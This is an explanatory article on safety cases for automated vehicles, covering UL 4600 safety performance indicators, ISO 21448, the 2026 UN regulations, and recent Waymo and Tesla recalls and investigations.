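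Uber's self-driving division, Uber ATG, was among the first members of the panel. On 16 July 2019, sixteen months after the crash, it published its *Safety Case Framework* under a Creative Commons licence so that other developers could reuse it. Nat Beuse, Uber ATG's head of safety, told Mobility Engineering Technology that the main claim was that the company's vehicles were "sufficiently safe to be on public roads". He described the safety case as a continuing process and said that anyone who adopted UL 4600 would still have work to do.

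A published framework lets outsiders check whether the company has left out an important claim. To judge whether the claims are true, they also need to see the evidence for a particular vehicle and software version. In the small safety case, the table would have looked convincing to an outsider, because only the test photographs showed the problem with the vests.

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes Waymo's own methods and presents UL 4600 as a suggested standard that prescribes no overall design process.

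### When a safety performance indicator exceeds its limit

A safety case may be wrong from the start, or it can become wrong after release because the software, the streets and the people on them change. UL 4600 therefore requires developers to monitor and act on safety performance indicators (SPIs), which are measurements with thresholds, while the cars are in use.

For the night-time safety case, a useful SPI is the number of late detections per 1,000 pedestrians who cross the car's path, with a threshold of 1. Developers can count many late detections automatically from stored sensor data. For example, if the network first detects a woman at 18 metres, the data may show that she was already in view at 30 metres.

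Suppose the fleet meets 40,000 crossing pedestrians in a month and detects 70 of them late, when the threshold allows 40. If the true rate were exactly at the threshold, and late detections were independent of each other, 70 or more would occur by chance in only about one month in 90,000. The measured rate is 1.75 per 1,000. With that rate, the earlier multiplication gives 1.75 collisions per 10 million kilometres instead of one.

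Nobody has been hurt, and the car may be no more dangerous than on the day of its release. But the developer now knows that the third sub-claim is false, so the argument no longer supports the main claim. The developer would have learned this much later from collisions alone. At one crossing every 10 kilometres, the fleet drove 400,000 kilometres that month, and over that distance it would hit 0.07 pedestrians on average.

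The developer can then look for a pattern in the late detections. Suppose 4,000 of the pedestrians wore dark clothes and the network detected 38 of them late, a rate of 9.5 per 1,000. Among the other 36,000 it detected 32 late, or 0.9 per 1,000, which is within the limit. The developer would then re-examine the staged crossings and the reflective vests. Until the network improves, the developer could reduce the car's speed at night.

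However, the SPI counts only late detections, so it omits pedestrians whom neither the network nor the other sensors ever detect, although they are in more danger than those detected late. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes "meta-SPIs" to monitor whether the indicators themselves work as expected. Here, people could examine a random sample of recordings every month and count the pedestrians that the automatic check missed.

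Ratiu and colleagues also observe that developers have many example SPIs to choose from but often do not explain how each contributes to safety. A developer might monitor hard braking across a fleet, for instance, without deciding which claim would fail if it became more frequent. The late-detection threshold avoids this problem because it is the same number as in the third sub-claim.

### UL 4600 beside ISO 21448

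ISO 21448 guides engineers in finding and reducing hazards, while UL 4600 provides criteria for assessing the resulting safety argument. The table compares them, using the dark clothes as an example of a surprise after release.

| | ISO 21448 | UL 4600 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Dangers without a fault, at all levels of driving automation and in emergency braking | All dangers to and from a vehicle while it drives without human supervision |
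| Typical question | Which conditions make this car behave dangerously? | Does the evidence support the claim that this car is safe? |
| Main result | Hazards, triggering conditions, test results and a recommendation on release | A safety case and a report on how far it conforms |
| People in dark clothes | A new triggering condition, which moves from Area 3 (unknown) to Area 2 (known) and starts another round of analysis | A breached SPI, which invalidates a sub-claim until the developer changes the car or the claim |

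UL 4600 and ISO 21448 overlap, since work under ISO 21448 also ends with an argument for release. The FAQ calls UL 4600 an umbrella under which other standards fit, though UL 4600 does not require any particular one. In the small safety case, an analysis under ISO 21448 could have identified dark clothes as a possible triggering condition, and an assurance argument under ISO/PAS 8800 could have supported the claim about the network.

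An SPI can reveal a problem before anyone knows its cause. For example, the 70 late detections exceeded the limit before the developer had thought about clothing. But a single strange event may not exceed any threshold. If a car brakes once for a photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van, the monthly figures hardly change, whereas an engineer following ISO 21448 would record a new triggering condition and look for others like it. A developer needs both methods because the perception network may have common weaknesses whose cause nobody knows, as well as rare ones that are obvious once seen.

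### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, covering Levels 3 to 5. They make a safety case compulsory wherever they become law. The forum adopted the same technical requirements under two treaties, as Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, explain:

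- UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries in which an authority must approve a vehicle type before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the EU members. The countries that apply it recognise each other's approvals.
- Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for a group that includes the United States, Canada and China. It binds nobody until a country turns it into national law.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice to the treaty's members (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives them six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object. That is unlikely, because CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of those agreed.

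The law firm Sidley describes the draft in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The manufacturer must run a safety management system (the company's procedures for managing safety from development until after release), with regular internal and external audits. It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible and that it understands their limits. The safety case must show, through claims, arguments and evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The authorities may demand demonstrations or further tests.

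After release, manufacturers must monitor the cars, report critical events promptly and submit safety data every year. Cars need a recorder for safety-relevant data. According to Sandhu and colleagues, reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD. A late detection that leads to none of these might not have to be reported, so manufacturers would still need their own SPIs to notice it.

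The rules require a level of safety at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver", but set no numerical limits. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the draft but objected that nobody can currently measure this standard. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), which wanted stricter oversight than the carmakers did, also asked for a way to measure it. The Alliance also complained that manufacturers must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations without being told how many scenarios are enough. ISO 21448 leaves that decision to the developer too.

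The rules do not appear to require evidence about how a perception network arrives at its outputs. The published accounts mention no such requirement, and Sidley notes that the draft does not mandate any specific technology. The Alliance's section-by-section objections also suggest that there is none. The Alliance protested that the simulation rules extended to the qualifications of individual staff, so it would very likely have objected to a duty to explain neural networks, which would have been far more burdensome. Manufacturers can offer mechanism evidence in support of a claim, but they can apparently gain approval with behavioural evidence alone.

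The framework assumes that a car's software does not change its behaviour by learning while driving. All cars with the same software version therefore keep the network that the manufacturer tested, and their records can be combined. The next update can still change the network.

The rules will have little immediate effect in the United States, where Waymo has driven most of its miles. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, mostly acts through investigations and recalls once the vehicles are on the road. Sidley says the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own law, though the text may influence American regulators. The UN group plans at least two rounds of amendments to the text, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle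 regulation.

### Objections and replies

A developer builds a safety case to support a conclusion it already wants to reach, that the car is safe to release. It chooses the claims and the evidence, and under UL 4600 it also defines "safe", so it may not look very hard at its own test photographs. The standard's prompts partly address this problem by forcing the team to consider inconvenient topics, though the team can still reach the wrong conclusion about them. SPIs address it better because they later test the argument against events the team does not control, provided that the team does not set thresholds so generous that the car can never exceed them.

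Independent review could reduce the bias, but UL 4600 allows an employee to do it. Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm. The Alliance prefers to allow reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, because there may be too few outside reviewers and they would need access to trade secrets. It noted that the UN draft required an independent review but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside. Consumer Reports warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without meaningful independent evaluation.

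Under Regulation No. 185 a public authority also assesses the safety case, which largely removes the problem of employees judging their employer but doesn't guarantee a competent assessment. The Alliance argued that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the draft envisages. It has an interest in saying so, since it opposes such reviews before release in the United States, but the work is difficult. In the small safety case, the test report was correct, and an official would have had to ask what the pedestrians were wearing to find the problem. An auditor who checks only that each claim has evidence attached would miss it.

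The public usually cannot check either. UL 4600 does not require a developer to publish anything, and the assessment report covers how well the safety case conforms to the standard but not what it contains. When the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Companies want to protect their designs, and the Alliance also fears that lawyers will use internal safety analyses against manufacturers in court. This fear deserves some weight, because engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to be used in court. But it does not justify withholding everything. Consumer Reports asks companies to report the miles driven as well as the crashes, and whether the car was outside its ODD or had asked for help. This information reveals little about the design, and outsiders could use it to check some of the main claims.

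In a Consumer Reports survey of December 2024, 59 per cent of American adults strongly supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver, and another 20 per cent somewhat supported it. A fixed test is cheap, gives the same result whoever runs it, and lets buyers compare cars. It would have revealed the problem with the vests if one of its dummies had worn a dark coat.

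A developer can easily game a fixed test when the system is a neural network. If the test consists of 50 published scenes, the developer can train the network on thousands of variations of them. The car will pass, but it may be no better than before at detecting people anywhere else. A safety case at least requires the developer to argue that its tests represent the streets where the car will drive.

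Regulators can review the safety case and also run their own confirmatory tests, as the UN draft allowed. The Alliance objected that the draft did not precisely define the scenarios for these tests. This imprecision is an advantage when testing a perception network, because a developer cannot train the network on scenes that the authority has not announced.

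## What failures on the road have shown

Once a car carries passengers, everyday driving can reveal errors in its safety case, including in parts that nobody at the company questioned. Waymo's recalls since 2025 concern hazards that the company addressed only after release. In two cases, the same kind of incident happened again after a repair.

### A low crash rate

The fleet that had these failures still seems to crash far less than human drivers do. In September 2026 Waymo claimed 95 per cent fewer serious crashes, a figure Rivers (2026) reported alongside the company's latest recalls in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In December 2025 the company had claimed twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, or about 92 per cent fewer, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

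A figure of this kind compares the cars' crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. With so many miles, chance adds little uncertainty. In a hypothetical case where human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes and Waymo's cars had 5, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction would be 88 to 98 per cent.

The human benchmark is easier to dispute, because Waymo makes the comparison itself and has a commercial interest in the result. Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, and the company counts the crashes they cause among those it prevents. The "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules is a harder standard. If such a driver had half as many serious crashes as the average, the benchmark would be 50 crashes to Waymo's 5, still a reduction of 90 per cent. The advantage would disappear completely only if the benchmark were 20 times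 too high, which seems unlikely.

A crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. Most of the incidents behind Waymo's recent recalls hurt nobody, so they would hardly change the 95 per cent figure.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA, the car passed close to students who were getting off and then went by the extended stop arm on the other side of the bus.

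Waymo explained the cause in the recall notice it filed on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). (In the United States, a recall can consist entirely of a software update.) Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released a version that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way while the school bus's lights were still flashing.

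The notice therefore establishes that the software was weak at prediction and ranked two rules in the wrong order. It mentions no perception failure, and the cars had stopped or were stopping, so their software had evidently detected the bus. Waymo does not explain why the new method misjudged these encounters, or whether a neural network made the predictions. As in the Tempe crash, where the software discarded tracking history, one part of the software became dangerous because of how it interacted with another.

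Any list of American traffic situations would include school buses. The interaction between the two rules was harder to foresee because the features for priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour. Retesting only the situations that had once been dangerous, as ISO recommended in 2019, would not have caught the problem. The developers would have had to repeat the tests that the old version passed, and run them long enough for the car to stop waiting for the bus.

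The monitoring required by the operation clause of ISO 21448 worked quite well at first. Waymo found the earliest known case through its own checks, on 22 September, in which a car slowed to 5 miles per hour and then went on. No police officer had noticed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, and by 17 November every affected car had new software. Waymo attributed 12 traffic tickets and no collisions to the behaviour.

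The Austin school district documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving while its school buses were picking up and dropping off children. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so. Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

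Further incidents with school buses occurred in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about eight weeks after the fix. The NTSB is investigating them along with the earlier ones and has not yet determined a probable cause.

### Whether the school-bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Most of the reported incidents occurred after Waymo completed the fix, according to Coglianese's *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and that opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

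Most incidents came after the fix, but this is weaker evidence against it than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer. The faulty version was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet was driving two million miles a week, for a total of 18 million miles. Since the fix, a growing fleet has driven very roughly 120 million miles during school terms. Even if the fix had cut incidents per mile by 80 per cent, there would have been 24 incidents after it for every 18 before.

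Waymo says that it has made significant improvements and has received no school-bus citations since March. Its 12 earlier citations came over seven weeks, during which the fleet drove about 14 million miles. From April to early November 2026, the fleet drove perhaps 75 million miles while schools were in session, and at the earlier rate Waymo would have received more than 60 citations. Receiving none would be strong evidence of improvement, if Waymo's claim is complete and officials have issued citations as readily as before.

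Both statements can be true. Many incidents may still have occurred over the winter with the November software, and later changes may have fixed the problem. Monthly counts would show whether this happened. A rate per thousand encounters with stopped buses would be better, and would make a good safety performance indicator. The total alone is not enough to determine why the cars kept passing buses. They may have kept yielding to priority vehicles in situations the fix did not cover, or they may have had a second weakness with the same effect. NHTSA intends to determine the causes in its query.

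### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has issued two recalls because its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo described the first series of incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The table's account of the second series draws on Rivers and on Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
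| 11 and 19 April | Six cases in Phoenix of cars driving past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones | Limits on freeway driving until the cars had better information about closures and responded to them better |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | New limits on freeway driving; first recall; new software from 16 June; return to freeways from 25 June |
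| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cases of cars in closed lanes | Software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Halt to all freeway driving in the country; second recall, filed on 19 November |

A day after the last of these incidents, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. A few days later, Waymo stopped freeway trips everywhere. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents behind the second recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving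 Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The June recall covers 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, all those able to use freeways without a driver. The November recall covers 4,488 cars of the fifth and sixth generations, apparently the entire fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis, citing closed freeway* notes that at least one report also gave 3,871 for November, but that is the June figure.

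The second recall thus covers the same dangerous behaviour in a larger group of cars. All fifth-generation cars had received the June software by 29 June. According to Wilkins, the autumn incidents involved both generations, so some of the cars that entered closed lanes in October or November had presumably already been repaired.

Waymo wrote in the June filing that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first cause is a planning error. A car could detect every cone and still swerve into a closed lane to avoid a slow lorry. The second is a recognition failure, and the company also wrote that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs.

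Even that does not establish that a perception network missed anything. A car that steers between two cones has probably detected both, but it may not have inferred that a row of cones closes the lane behind the cones. Either a neural network or a rule that an engineer wrote could be responsible for that inference. The filing does not assign the causes to individual incidents. For the autumn, Wilkins quotes a phrase about "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He credits it to the DMV but links it to the recall filing. The phrase again covers both recognition and response.

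The June software addressed both causes. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and slowed the car whenever it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The incidents behind the second recall began on 1 October, more than three months after the return to freeways. The repair may have prevented most entries until then, or the cars may have driven few freeway miles at first. Nobody can calculate whether the rate of entries fell without knowing how many construction zones the cars passed.

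Roadworks were as foreseeable as school buses, and the six-layer model of a scene has a layer for them and other temporary changes. But a scenario library could contain hundreds of construction zones and still omit one with seven cones spaced widely enough for a car to drive between them.

### Water, hand signals and a hidden child

Other recalls show that perception is not always at fault. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the cars did this "in response to detecting" the water. Detection had worked, at least in the cases Waymo described, and the weakness was in how the cars responded. A scenario search using a perfect object list could have found this weakness if the simulator included water on the road.

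On the day of the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another covering intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. It is unclear from Claims Journal's account whether the software lost the instruction or treated the officer's disappearance as permission to go. No detector can find a person who is out of sight, but either failure would be a problem of memory and rules, which engineers can specify. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

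An earlier Waymo recall, in May 2025, covered more than 1,200 cars after 16 collisions with chains, gates and other barriers between 2022 and late 2024. None caused an injury, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls 1,200 Self-Driving Vehicles After Minor Collisions* (2025). Chains across driveways are common enough that somebody could have listed them as test scenarios beforehand, yet the 16 collisions emerged only over many months of driving. A thin chain might well be hard to perceive, but the number of collisions doesn't show whether perception was at fault.

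In a more serious case, in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school at drop-off time. The child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Mobileye's RSS rules already covered this situation in 2017, so it was foreseeable. It is not yet settled whether the car was driving slowly enough for a street with children about, or whether any car could have stopped in time.

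### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

The clearest suspected perception problem involves driver assistance, where a human driver must watch the road and is responsible for driving. NHTSA is examining crashes that happened in poor visibility while Tesla's Full Self-Driving was on. Its engineering analysis, the last stage before it closes a case or pushes for a recall, covers about 3.2 million vehicles in the United States and nine crashes, including one that was fatal and another that caused an injury. These details come from 凤凰网科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report that relays coverage from the American site Electrek.

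In these nine crashes, glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view. That establishes a triggering condition and a limit of the sensors, but not how the perception network responded. The network may have missed an obstacle, detected it too late or located it incorrectly, and each failure would need a different remedy. People also crash in fog without driver assistance, and without the number of miles driven, the nine crashes don't give a rate to compare with theirs.

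A driver-assistance system needs to detect when its view is poor and warn the driver in time. In 2024 Tesla changed its alert for degraded operation from red to yellow and removed the sound, a change NHTSA is examining. If the alert came too late or was too easy to overlook, a driver could have kept trusting cameras that the car had classed as unreliable. The alert's colour would not have mattered in cases where the software failed to detect the poor visibility.

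The driver is also a poor backup in these conditions, because low sun and fog impair human eyes as well as cameras. The two therefore tend to fail together, like the two hypothetical sensors in the earlier fog example. Radar would be less affected. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove the front radar from its Model 3 and Model Y. According to earlier reports, engineers had warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, overruled them. He later agreed in private messages that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but said that no good enough radar was available.

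In July 2026 NHTSA ordered Tesla to provide, by 12 August, the records behind an internal document whose title translates as "Radar saves us". The agency thinks the document may show what Tesla knew about the weaknesses of cameras without radar. Glare and fog were always known hazards, regardless of what the document contains. It is harder to determine how the network behaves as the image degrades and when the car should stop driving itself.

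### Repairs that cover only known cases

Waymo's engineers knew of at least 13 freeway incidents from April and May when they wrote the June software. Suppose they replayed 13 in simulation and the new software stayed out of the closed lane every time. Even if these were a random sample of the situations in which the old software failed, and the engineers had not seen them before, the result would be compatible with the new software failing in one such situation out of five. The replays would be weaker evidence than that, because the engineers had seen the incidents and designed the repair around them.

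Engineers need to know the cause of the 13 cases to generalize from them to others. After the May incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes. Yet the filing that followed listed two quite different causes joined by "and/or". If the company knew no more than that, it could check whether the new software handled the known closures but had little basis for predicting which other arrangements of cones, signs and traffic it would fail on. The April measures fit this pattern too. They were introduced after cars had driven past closed ramps, but in May other cars entered between cones from the next lane.

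A more ordinary explanation is that the engineers understood the problem but their repairs did not go far enough. Construction zones vary widely, and a repair that prevents nine entries in ten will still leave some in a fleet of thousands. If the repairs were only incomplete, later incidents should resemble the earlier ones, whereas if they missed a wider class, later incidents should look new. On 9 November three cars entered lanes marked with cones, much as seven had done in May, which favours incomplete repairs. The rolling roadblock involved a moving police car and looks more like a different member of the wider class, though one incident is weak evidence.

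The school-bus case is also evidence against blaming opaque networks too much. Waymo could state the cause precisely, including the release that introduced it and the two conflicting rules, and incidents still followed. Kim and colleagues' repairs to Baidu's readable planning code held, but only in the simulator used to find the failures. On the road, engineers can use a readable cause to decide what to change, but not to determine whether the same behaviour has other causes.

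The record supports the fairly narrow lesson that a repair that passes the known cases may fail on similar ones. Without an account of how the software reached its decision, engineers cannot tell which similar cases the repair covers. They can reduce this uncertainty by varying each known case, for example by changing the cone spacing, the light and the traffic alongside. They can also withhold some real incidents from the people who write the repair, although with 13 incidents there are few to withhold.

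Restricting the ODD doesn't require knowing why the system failed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits for its cars and updated their maps while it worked on its response to flooded lanes. Waymo's halt to freeway trips is a similar restriction for closed lanes. In 2025, the Austin school district asked for a restriction of this kind for a few hours on school days. It would have prevented incidents during those hours whether or not Waymo had found the right cause.
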